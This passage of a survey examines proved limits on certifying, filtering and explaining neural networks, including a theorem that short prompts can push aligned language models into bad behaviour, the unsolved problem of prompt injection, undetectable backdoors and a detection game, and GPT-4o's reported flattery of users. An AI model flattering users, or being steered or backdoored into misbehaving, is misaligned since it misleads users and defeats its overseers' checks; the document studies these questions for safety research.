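Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analyzing the network's weights. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them and outputs the most common label. The guarantee applies to this combined procedure, not to the original network.

Suppose the noise in each value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the most common label appears with probability p, which is more than ½. Let a fraction p of a bell curve lie below the point z standard deviations above its mean. Then no change of ℓ2 size less than σz can alter the output. This is because the most fragile network that gives this label with probability p has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, at a distance of σz from the input. The label remains the most common one until the change moves the input to that boundary, and every other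 network with the same p withstands changes at least as large.

Nobody can measure p exactly, but if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and z is about 2.46. With σ = 0.25, the guarantee covers ℓ2 changes of up to 0.62. This is useful if the attacker changes only a few pixels. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it covers changes of up to 15 brightness steps to any 100 colour values.

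The guarantee is much weaker for ℓ∞ changes. An attacker who changes all d values by ε produces an ℓ2 change of ε√d, so the ℓ∞ guarantee is only 0.62/√d. That is 2.8 brightness steps for a CIFAR-10 picture but 0.4 of a step for the larger picture, which is less than the smallest change a screen can show. To guarantee eight steps at the larger size, σ would have to be about 4.9, nearly five times the difference between black and white. The network's input would then be almost entirely noise. Improving the guarantee would require a different kind of noise or more information about the network. A better proof alone would not be enough, because the network with the flat boundary does fail at the guaranteed distance.

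### Rice's theorem and the verification of all programs

For the networks discussed so far, some method can always find the answer, though it may be slow. An undecidable problem is harder, because no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that many questions about programs are undecidable. If a property concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

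The proof builds on Turing's halting problem. Suppose "safe" is such a property and a program that never answers is not safe. Given any program H, we can write a new program that first runs H, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like a program known to be safe. The new program is safe if H stops and not safe if H runs forever. An algorithm that could always determine whether a program is safe could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

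Several recent papers apply this theorem to AI. The argument has four steps:

1. An AI system is a computer program.
2. Safety is a property of what the system does, and some programs are safe while others are not.
3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe.
4. Therefore, nobody can verify that an AI system is safe.

The first three steps are correct if someone has defined safety exactly, but the fourth does not follow. An algorithm that fails on some programs may still succeed on the one a manufacturer wants to sell, just as Reluplex succeeded on the ACAS Xu networks.

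Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept this point. They say their article "rephrases established theorems", and they use Rice's theorem to argue for a different way of building AI. An ordinary network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always stops. If its input is L bits long, a program can in principle try all 2^L inputs and check every output. The problem is therefore decidable, but five 32-bit inputs give about 10⁴⁸ cases, which is far too many to try.

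Melo and colleagues recommend designing a system so that its safety is easy to prove, rather than trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards. In their main example, a second program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system is safe whatever the network does, but the default may be useless, and someone has to write a checking program that correctly recognises unsafe outputs. AI agents run a network repeatedly in a loop and may never stop. For these, a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps makes the problem decidable again.

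In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once for all systems and all inputs. Agarwal says that the individual results are well established and that combining them is new. The first part of the argument uses the NP-hardness of verifying ReLU networks and, for systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that only NP-hardness applies to today's language models, because they have limited context and finite precision.

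Agarwal's second theorem is supposed to hold even if P equals NP. Agarwal argues that a fast verifier can test only a limited number of inputs, and that a safe and an unsafe system may agree on all of them. In his example, a system outputs 1 when its input exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as safe if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs unless a test input falls between those values. But a verifier that can read the system's weights can compare θ with 0.05 directly. The proof relies on an unstated assumption that the verifier sees only outputs. If P did equal NP, a fast, sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks would exist. The theorem therefore limits testing from the outside, and a regulator could avoid that limit by requiring access to the weights.

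Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs, in which interval analysis proved the desired property on 49% of the intended region but could not prove it on 64% or more. This illustrates the weakness of interval analysis rather than a limit on verification, because complete verifiers can easily handle networks that small.

A proof that a system is safe may no longer apply if the system later rewrites itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next change will preserve its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita describes this as Rice's theorem "applied one level up", with the property "stays as safe as it was" in place of "is safe". The theorem is new, but its proof needs no new method.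 The paper also acknowledges that the safety of a single fixed and finite system is decidable, though checking it may take too long.

Gumbau Mezquita then draws the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can tell whether a system already known to be safe will still be safe after its next change. This does not follow, and the paper's own example is a counterexample. There, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the change removes its answers to all inputs except 0. The change makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The theorem's undecidable question is whether the program was safe before the change. The stronger conclusion is true for some other rules of self-modification, but not for all.

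The paper also concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. The filter that Melo and colleagues describe is a counterexample. A system that can rewrite everything except the program that checks its outputs, and cannot bypass that program, can keep changing its behaviour indefinitely while every output still passes the check.

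## Limits on making language models robust

The theorems about images assume a fixed number of values per input, a distance between inputs, and a correct label for each input. None of these assumptions carries over directly to a language model, a network that continues a text by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Texts range in length from one word to whole books, and they consist of separate symbols, so nothing lies halfway between two words. The number of changed words isn't a useful measure of a perturbation's size, because changing one word turns "take with food" into "take without food", while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning.

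Chatbots also fail differently from classifiers. A question to a chatbot has many acceptable answers, and developers worry more about unwanted behaviour, such as help with a crime, than about a wrong label. Somebody has to define "unwanted" before anyone can prove anything about it. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes attacks by a system's own user, who wants output the developer has forbidden, from indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides hostile instructions in material the model reads.

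### A model as a mixture

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, do without a distance between inputs. They treat a model as a probability distribution P over texts and assume that every sentence has a score for a given behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They then split the distribution into an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

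P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊.

The number α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the model has read anything. Alignment, which here means training a model to behave well, makes α small. A prompt, the text that a user gives the model, then changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

odds of P₋ after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt).

Their main theorem has two conditions. After every possible prompt, the next sentence from the ill-behaved part must have an average score of at most γ, a negative number. The two parts must also be distinguishable: in a text drawn from the ill-behaved part, each further sentence must add more than β, on average, to the logarithm of the ratio P₋/P₊, however long the text already is. For any margin m, there is then a prompt of about

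(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/m) + ln 4)

sentences after which the whole model's next sentence has an average score below γ + m.

Suppose α is one in a billion, β is 10 and m is 0.1. The formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Each sentence multiplies the odds by about 22,000. After two sentences the ill-behaved part has a third of the weight, and after three it has more than 99.9%. If α were a billion times smaller, five sentences would be enough. The required length grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so making bad behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt only a little.

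For the Llama models that Meta released in 2023, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With the same margin, this gives lengths of two to seven sentences. The estimates are rough because nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so the researchers used separately trained stand-ins. They also found that β was about five times larger in a model with alignment training than in one without. If training cut α from one in a thousand to one in a billion but made β five times larger, the main term of the formula, ln(1/α)/β, would fall by 40%. They leave open the conjecture that alignment training generally increases β.

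### How well the premises hold

The mixture alone is a weak assumption, because any distribution can be split into two parts, for instance by the sources of the training text. The strong assumption is that one part stays ill-behaved after every prompt. Wolf and colleagues summarise their result as covering any behaviour that a model shows with positive probability, but that is too broad without this assumption. For example, a model might produce a rude sentence at random once in a million sentences, whatever it has just read. Rudeness then has a positive probability, but no prompt can make it more frequent. The theorem doesn't apply to this model, because if one part of it stayed rude, with any fixed weight α, long rude texts would be far more common than they are.

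Real language models adapt to what they read, and Wolf and colleagues found that Llama models represent good and bad examples of a behaviour in separate clusters. Both facts make the mixture a plausible approximation, but neither shows that some part of a model stays ill-behaved after every prompt.

Distinguishability can fail if the well-behaved part also adapts to the prompt. For example, that part might include court records that quote pages of abuse. After the first page, another abusive sentence would be nearly equally likely under both parts, so the ratio would almost stop growing. Wolf and colleagues have a version of the theorem that allows the difference between the parts to shrink slowly, with a different formula for the prompt length.

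The theorem allows prompts of any length, but a real model can process only a limited amount of text at once. This limit rules out the theorem's prompt only if the length given by the formula doesn't fit. With β at 10 and room for 1,000 sentences, α would have to be below about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁰ for the prompt not to fit. Even then, a shorter prompt might work, because the formula gives a length that is sufficient but may be longer than necessary.

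The proof defines its prompt in terms of the ill-behaved part, which outsiders can't access, so it doesn't show that such prompts are easy to find. In the researchers' experiments on a Llama 2 chat model, however, the behaviour changed after about three sentences, much as the theory predicts. The difficulty of finding such prompts therefore gave that model little protection, though newer models may differ.

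The theorem also assumes that the model's answer reaches the user unchecked. Wolf and colleagues extend it to systems that generate several answers and return the best one, but not to systems in which a separate program can block an answer. They recommend methods that control the model while it runs, such as adjusting its internal activations.

Safeguards outside the model also have limits. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) studies programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Suppose such a program leaves every safe prompt unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. If prompts vary continuously from safe to unsafe, the program must also leave some prompt on the borderline unchanged. Under further conditions, a whole region of unsafe prompts remains unsafe after rewriting. But actual texts are discrete, so the guaranteed failures may lie at points that correspond to no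 text. The theorem also doesn't cover systems that can reject a prompt, as many real filters do. Cryptographers have proved other limits on input filters.

### Advice that reaches both sides

Even a perfect filter needs a rule about which answers to withhold, and the same answer can help one person and harm another. For example, an explanation of how a fraud works helps people recognise it but may also help a fraudster. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, ask whether a sufficiently capable AI could always find advice that helps only the people it should.

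In the paper's model, a defender and an attacker play a game once, and whatever one gains the other loses. An AI with unlimited computing power advises them, but it can't tell which of them is reading, so both receive the same advice.

For example, suppose a guard can protect one of two sites while an attacker chooses one to attack. The guard loses 3 points if an attack on the first site succeeds and 1 point if an attack on the second succeeds. The guard's best plan is to protect the first site with probability ¾, which keeps the average loss to ¾ of a point whatever the attacker does. The attacker's best plan is to attack the first site with probability ¼. This game is easy to solve by hand, but one with thousands of options takes a long computation.

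Knowing the defender's best plan makes the attacker's easier to find. The defender's plan shows which options the defender uses and which of the attacker's options are best against that plan. Except in unusual games, these two lists are equally long, and the attacker's plan is the only solution to a set of linear equations. If q is the probability of attacking the first site, the equation in the example is 1 − q = 3q, so q = ¼. Many processors working in parallel can solve linear equations very quickly. But finding a best plan from scratch is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and researchers expect that some of those problems can't be sped up this way.

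Mattsson and colleagues assume that the attacker can compute everything the defender can, and can also solve linear equations. They prove that three conditions can't all hold:

1. The advice always lets the defender compute her best plan.
2. In at least one game, the attacker can't compute his best plan.
3. Both players receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

If the defender can compute her plan from public advice, the attacker can compute it too and then solve the equations for his own plan. Any two of the three conditions can hold together, provided the attacker can't find his best plan in every game without help. Private advice meets the first and second, public advice meets the first and third, and giving no advice meets the second and third.

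"Harm" in this theorem means only that the attacker can compute his best plan. The defender may still gain from public advice. A guard who chooses a site by tossing a coin loses 1.5 on average to an attacker who always attacks the first site, while a guard who follows the public advice loses ¾, even if the attacker has read it. The computing limits are also stylised, since ordinary computers routinely solve large games of this type. Mattsson and colleagues give a second version based on a harder problem, in which the defender divides resources of unequal strength between two targets. That version shows a real tradeoff only if P differs from NP.

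They also study games in which an AI knows a fact the players don't. In one, a defender and an attacker search for a treasure hidden in one of two places, and each gets half of it on average. Telling only the defender where it is raises her average share to three quarters, but telling both players leaves it at half. In another game, some facts favour the defender and others favour the attacker. Publishing only the facts that favour the defender raises her average payoff from ½ to ¾, while publishing everything leaves it at ½. So answering only some questions can be better for the defender than answering all or none.

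Refusals can also reveal information. In a third game, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the AI announces when the defender is strong because this deters attacks. The attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness, and the defender's average payoff falls from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it. A developer could prevent this by committing in advance to an AI that never reveals whether the defender is strong or weak.

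The theorem's third condition is the easiest for a developer to drop. Mattsson and colleagues point out that companies already release some of their most capable models only to approved users at first.

### Whether anyone can fully prevent prompt injection

Official bodies and laboratories doubt that prompt injection will ever disappear, mostly without relying on a theorem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C says such attacks "may never be totally mitigated". The argument is based on how the models work. Programmers can remove SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases, by keeping commands and data separate, but a language model doesn't distinguish between the two because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining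 risk may not be a good use for a language model.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. That judgement rests on OpenAI's experience with its browser agent, a program that clicks and types on a user's behalf. OpenAI had trained a model to search for weaknesses in the agent. The search found a new class of attacks, which OpenAI then trained the agent to resist.

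Prompt injection was still an open problem in 2026. In June, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, had called it an "unresolved problem". In August, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported that OWASP still ranked it the most dangerous threat to language models.

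NIST's 2025 guide mentioned theoretical results implying that full robustness may be impossible "without additional assumptions". In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) sets out the proof, which adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any checking program, the proof constructs a true statement that the program can't confirm.

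The conclusion about guardrails doesn't follow. The unconfirmable statement has the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". It concerns how far x can be compressed, which a filter doesn't need to know to block x. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "password". A short program can enforce this policy perfectly, yet Vassilev's theorem applies to the policy too. The proof even uses a program that goes through all forbidden prompts up to a given length, so it assumes that a program can identify them. The arguments from Rice's theorem about verifying AI systems have the same flaw, because they also apply a limit on one question to a different question. In practice, the difficulty is specifying exactly which prompts are harmful. NIST's advice to keep searching for weaknesses, update the guardrails and limit the damage from failures makes sense without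 the proof.

Two other papers are closer to the argument from how models work. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible if a model represents instructions and data the same way and nothing enforces a separation between them. The proof doesn't rule out perfect prevention in a design that enforces a separation. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) considers an agent that receives a claim it can't verify. The agent sees the same words whether the claim is true or false, so it has to respond the same way, even if acting is right in one case and wrong in the other. The theorem doesn't show that every agent will face such a pair of cases, because that depends on what the agent can check.

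Developers can guarantee protection against some attacks by restricting what the agent may do. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for a limited class of injections, provided the agent permanently loses the tools these injections could cause it to misuse as soon as it reads untrusted text.

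## Whether some networks are too complex to be understood

A hospital that can't prove a network robust might still use it if doctors could find out how it reaches its answers. Some researchers argue that this is hopeless for large networks because they are inherently opaque. To test that claim, one has to fix what counts as understanding. Suppose a reader wants a description, no longer than some limit, from which to work out the network's outputs to a stated accuracy for a stated set of inputs. The network is inherently opaque to a reader who can never both obtain such a description and use it. There are three possible reasons:

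- No description that short is accurate enough.
- A short, accurate description exists, but no fast method can find it from the weights.
- Somebody can find the description, but no person can use it.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind network that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, can be described briefly, but the description is of little use to a person. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, published *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* in June 2026. The piece points out that the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed (the starting number for the random choices in training) are in principle enough to specify the whole network. Reproducing the network from this description would take a vast amount of computing, and a chess player who read the program would still not know why AlphaZero prefers one move to another.

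### The argument from length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program can include a translator from one language to another. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model. Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem states that if an explanation's complexity is lower than the model's by more than a certain constant, the two give different outputs for at least one input. If they always gave the same output, the explanation's shorter program would also compute the model, which contradicts the model's higher complexity.

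Very few functions have a short, exact explanation. There are 1,024 possible 10-bit inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that answer yes or no to each one. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ programs are shorter than 100 bits, so even if each computed a different function, fewer than one function in 10²⁷⁸ would have an exact explanation that short.

Allowing some errors hardly helps. For all but about one in 10²⁵ of these functions, every explanation of up to 100 bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. The proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the length of the full table of answers. Rao claims the same result for explanations nearly as long as the table, but that can't be right, because a program that stores 90% of the table and answers "no" for the rest is wrong on only about 5% of the inputs of a typical function.

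### Whether the argument applies to trained networks

A trained network does not compute a typical random function. Knowing 900 of a random function's 1,024 answers reveals nothing about the other 124, but a useful network labels new inputs far better than chance, so it must have learned some regularity in the task. Its function may still be very complex, but the counting argument does not show that it is.

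An explanation can also be nearly perfect without being exact. A model might follow a simple rule on all 64-bit inputs except a million scattered at random. An exact description has to list those exceptions, which takes about 45 million bits. The simple rule alone is wrong on one input in 18 trillion. The Complexity Gap Theorem implies that the rule fails somewhere, but for most purposes the failures would not matter.

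Many users need an explanation for only some inputs. For a smooth function, Rao divides the space of inputs into small cells and stores one value for each. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of cells once for each input dimension, a factor of about 10³⁰¹ in 1,000 dimensions. If the data lie on a 10-dimensional surface within that space, the factor is only 1,024. The number of cells is an upper limit on the length needed. For example, a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs is a smooth function, but 1,000 weights describe it exactly.

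A smooth function may vary so little near a single input that one number describes it well enough there. Rao claims that explanations also stay short for larger neighbourhoods, but the proof leaves out the bits needed to store a value for each cell. Theorems about feature attribution set other limits on explanations of single decisions.

For some purposes, it is enough to know that a network has one particular property. Katz and colleagues, for example, proved safety properties of collision-avoidance networks without a readable account of how those networks work.

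Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, notes that too much information overwhelms the person receiving an explanation. Explanations of the same form must therefore leave out more as models grow. But Sarkar also points out that an employee can explain being late by saying that the bus was cancelled, without describing what happened in the employee's brain. This explanation works because the listener wanted to know only one thing.

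### An argument from good performance

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, do not rely on random functions. They assume instead that the task is complex and that the model does it well. Let C(Y|X) be the length of the shortest program that turns an input X into the right answer Y, and let Q(Y|X) be the probability that the model gives that answer. An explanation is completely faithful if a program can compute the model's probabilities from it as precisely as desired. Apart from small terms, Suzuki and Wang prove that

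length of the explanation + average of log₂(1/Q(Y|X)) ≥ average of C(Y|X).

The inequality holds because anyone with the explanation can use it to compress answers. A good code uses about log₂(1/Q) bits for an answer to which the model gives probability Q. The explanation and the coded answer together make a program that produces the answer, so together they can't be shorter than the shortest such program. If right answers have an average complexity of 10,000 bits and the explanation has 2,000 bits, the coded answers must average at least 8,000 bits, which means the model gives the right answers extremely low probabilities.

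Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI should be governed on the assumption that explanations are always incomplete. Their advice to explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application is sensible, but the inequality is too weak to show that every explanation is incomplete. A program can produce any answer by storing it, so C(Y|X) is never much more than the length of the answer. The inequality therefore can't rule out an explanation that is longer than a typical answer. For a classifier with 1,000 labels, an answer takes only 10 bits. Nobody expects to find a completely faithful 1,000-word explanation of a chatbot that writes 500 words at a time, but the inequality doesn't exclude one.

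### Conclusions about regulation and value

Rao draws a stronger conclusion in a "regulatory impossibility theorem". It states that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. The proof has three steps:

1. If nobody restricts capabilities, a model's complexity can exceed any limit on what people can understand.
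2. Every explanation within that limit is then wrong for some input.
3. As the gap in complexity grows, the error stops being negligible.

The third step doesn't follow, because the theorem Rao cites for it guarantees only one wrong output, however large the gap is. The model with a million exceptions has a gap of about 45 million bits, yet the simple rule is almost never wrong. The first step also assumes that capability requires complexity, but AlphaZero plays chess better than any person and has a short description.

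Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contain a contradiction, because it requires that users of complex, accurate systems be able to interpret the output. But a user can often interpret an output without an exact copy of the model, so the theorem doesn't establish a contradiction. Rao is right to give the more modest advice that a regulator who demands explanations should specify how much error they may contain.

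In March 2026, Cheng went further in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, arguing that the valuable abilities of language models are the ones that rules can't capture. If people could fully explain a language model, Cheng reasons, they would have a complete set of readable rules for its behaviour. That set would be an expert system, a type of program from the 1980s that applied if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set can exist.

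The expert systems people wrote were weaker, but that is little evidence about rule sets nobody has written. A language model running on a computer already follows exact rules for multiplying, adding and comparing numbers. A person can read any one of these rules, but not billions of them in a lifetime. If "readable" means that a person can read the whole set, Cheng's argument may show that no readable set of rules matches a language model, but it wouldn't show that every valuable ability is unexplainable. Adding two numbers is a valuable ability, for example, and schoolchildren learn the complete rules for it.

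Cheng also argues that language and formulas can't capture variables that all depend on one another. Newton's equations are a counterexample, because they describe in a few lines how three bodies move under gravity, even though each body's motion depends on the other two. Sarkar uses the same example to point out that the equations don't provide a general formula for where the bodies will be, so people have to calculate the motion step by step. A short description can therefore be exact and still leave most questions unanswered. Cheng accepts that local and approximate explanations are valuable for science and safety.

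### Programs that are hard to read on purpose

Cryptography provides a better argument for opacity. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but is hard to read. Ideally, someone with the code would learn nothing they couldn't learn by running the program on inputs of their choice. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. As *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) explains, they constructed programs with a property that anyone can quickly recover from any version of the code, but not by running it.

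Two programs that share two long secret strings, a and b, illustrate the idea. The first, the lock, outputs b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise. The second, the tester, takes a program as input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b. Anyone with the lock's code, however garbled, can give it to the tester and get a 1. Someone who can only send inputs to the two programs would have to guess a long secret string to get anything but zeros. The code therefore always reveals something that running the programs does not.

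Barak's theorem does not rule out a weaker kind of protection called indistinguishability obfuscation. This protection applies to circuits, which are programs made of simple logic gates such as AND and NOT. If two circuits of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, no fast algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) credit Jain, Lin and Sahai with constructing such a method in 2021, based on well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard to compute.

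Suppose two circuits of the same size produce the same outputs in different ways. If a fast method could determine from an obfuscated circuit which way the original worked, it could also tell the two obfuscated versions apart, which the guarantee rules out. A reader can still learn whatever every circuit of that size with the same outputs would reveal, but not which one was the original.

The same holds for neural networks, because ReLUs can act as logic gates, as they do in the proof that verification is NP-hard. Anyone can therefore turn an obfuscated circuit into a network with the same outputs. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, some networks have an orderly design that no fast method, present or future, can recover from their weights.

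### Whether training could produce such a network

Cryptographers build these networks deliberately, whereas training only adjusts weights to reduce errors. Christiano and colleagues, who did this work at ARC, think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their cryptographic construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated informally, meaning that its mechanism is merely very hard to work out.

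*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) describes a task that might lead a trained network to encrypt its own information. The network receives a number x and must output the remainder when gˣ is divided by a large prime p. This is quick to compute, but nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to recover x from the result. A tool that could quickly read x from the network's final layer would therefore solve a problem that some encryption relies on. But the example hides only the input. The network's function can be described in one line, so someone could understand the network completely and still be unable to recover x. Gradient descent also probably would not find such a network when p is large.

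Christiano and colleagues study the more practical question of whether a defender can notice when a network is about to misbehave. They define a game about backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger.

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no function f from a known class.
2. Someone draws a trigger at random from that distribution.
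3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and has to say which.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker. The defender sees the function's full description and a particular input. The input is included because, under cryptographic assumptions, hidden behaviour can be undetectable to someone who examines only the model.

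With unlimited computing power, the defender's best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. The winning strategy learns the function again from random examples, predicts the answer for the suspicious input, and repeats this many times. If most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender reports a backdoor. For example, if ε is one in a million and VC is 1,000, each round can use about 200,000 examples. At least 80% of the rounds then contain no altered input, and with enough rounds the defender wins about 98.5% of the time.

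A real defender needs a fast strategy, and Christiano and colleagues prove that one exists for every class of functions that an algorithm can learn quickly and reliably from examples. But if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, no fast strategy works for all circuits of moderate size. The attacker can then limit every fast defender to barely more than a 50% chance of winning. A defender with unlimited computing power would win almost every time against the same attack, so the circuit contains the information needed to win, but no fast defender can reliably extract it.

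Decision trees are easier to defend. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that affects very few of them requires a long series of tests in either the original or the altered tree. Random inputs seldom follow such a long path. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most about one random input in 1,000 reaches a twentieth test. The defender can therefore count the tests and report a backdoor if there are too many. This takes no longer than running the tree once. It works by examining the tree's mechanism, as researchers hope to do for networks by recovering their internal circuits.

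The game is an imperfect model of a network that becomes deceptive through training, because in that case nobody draws the trigger at random. The developer also has access to the training data and the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks. In the cryptographic construction, a defender who had the attacker's original key could easily find the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that records of training might help a developer in a similar way.

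### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that surprising behaviour in a network always has an explanation. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a paper from ARC, takes this idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would assume there was a reason even before anyone found it. A trained network is similarly surprising because it makes far fewer errors than a network with random weights.

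ARC's formal version concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs with that ending, and if the outputs were random, each would have a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of ending in n zeros too. The chance that none of them does is about

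(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, on average 1,024 of these inputs would give an output that also ends in ten zeros, and the chance that none would is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has the property, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checking algorithm V, which receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

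- for every C with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice serves as the reason, but it need not be a proof, because V may also accept some circuits that lack the property. If the second condition covered every circuit without the property, instead of 99% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This would mean, roughly, that every logic puzzle with no solution has a short, easily checked proof that it has none. Most computer scientists doubt that, but ARC's version is much weaker.

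Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a March 2025 post, shows that the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself under a plausible extra assumption. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to prove it. ARC also says it might lose faith that networks are explainable and change its research programme if the conjecture turned out to be false.

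The conjecture is compatible with obfuscation because it requires only that a reason exists and is short enough to check, not that a fast method can find it. The reason also doesn't have to make sense to people. ARC wants explanations that a computer can use to estimate the risk of rare failures, and it does not think it is safe to assume that people could understand the structures involved.

By June 2026, ARC had accepted that standard analysis of a network's weights would be hopeless in the worst case, where someone had obfuscated them. It plans to watch training and record each new structure as it forms. It already has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks more efficiently than running them on random inputs, but the guarantee holds only on average over networks with randomly chosen weights. Its work on finding the structure that training adds is much less advanced,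 and ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

### Answers to sceptics

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to the claim that interpretability "cannot be achieved in any meaningful sense". Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, and biologists aren't discouraged. This argument doesn't hold for every such system, because people also design and build obfuscated programs, which are meant to be hard to understand. But it is reasonable for networks that nobody has tried to disguise. Researchers can read every weight, repeat any calculation exactly and change one part at a time, which biologists can rarely do. Potts accepts that current methods may not provide the insight people want, and treats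 that as a reason to look for better ones.

Potts tells sceptics that interpretability has improved AI, citing Zeiler and Fergus, who used a new attribution method in 2013 to find an image classifier that was then among the best in the world. But as of August 2025, Potts knew of no clear case in which interpretability had made AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and developers fixed the problem by changing its training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of the network's internal workings played no part. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AI systems to search for failures. Potts would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because behavioural tests will eventually fall short as models take on work with higher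 stakes.

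## What explanations of single decisions cannot deliver

When a neural network rejects a loan application, the applicant wants to know what led to that decision, and the law may entitle them to a reason. They don't need a short description of the whole network, and there may not be one. The usual kind of explanation is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input, or feature, by its contribution to the output. Features might be income and savings in a loan application, or pixels in a photograph.

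### How SHAP and Integrated Gradients assign scores

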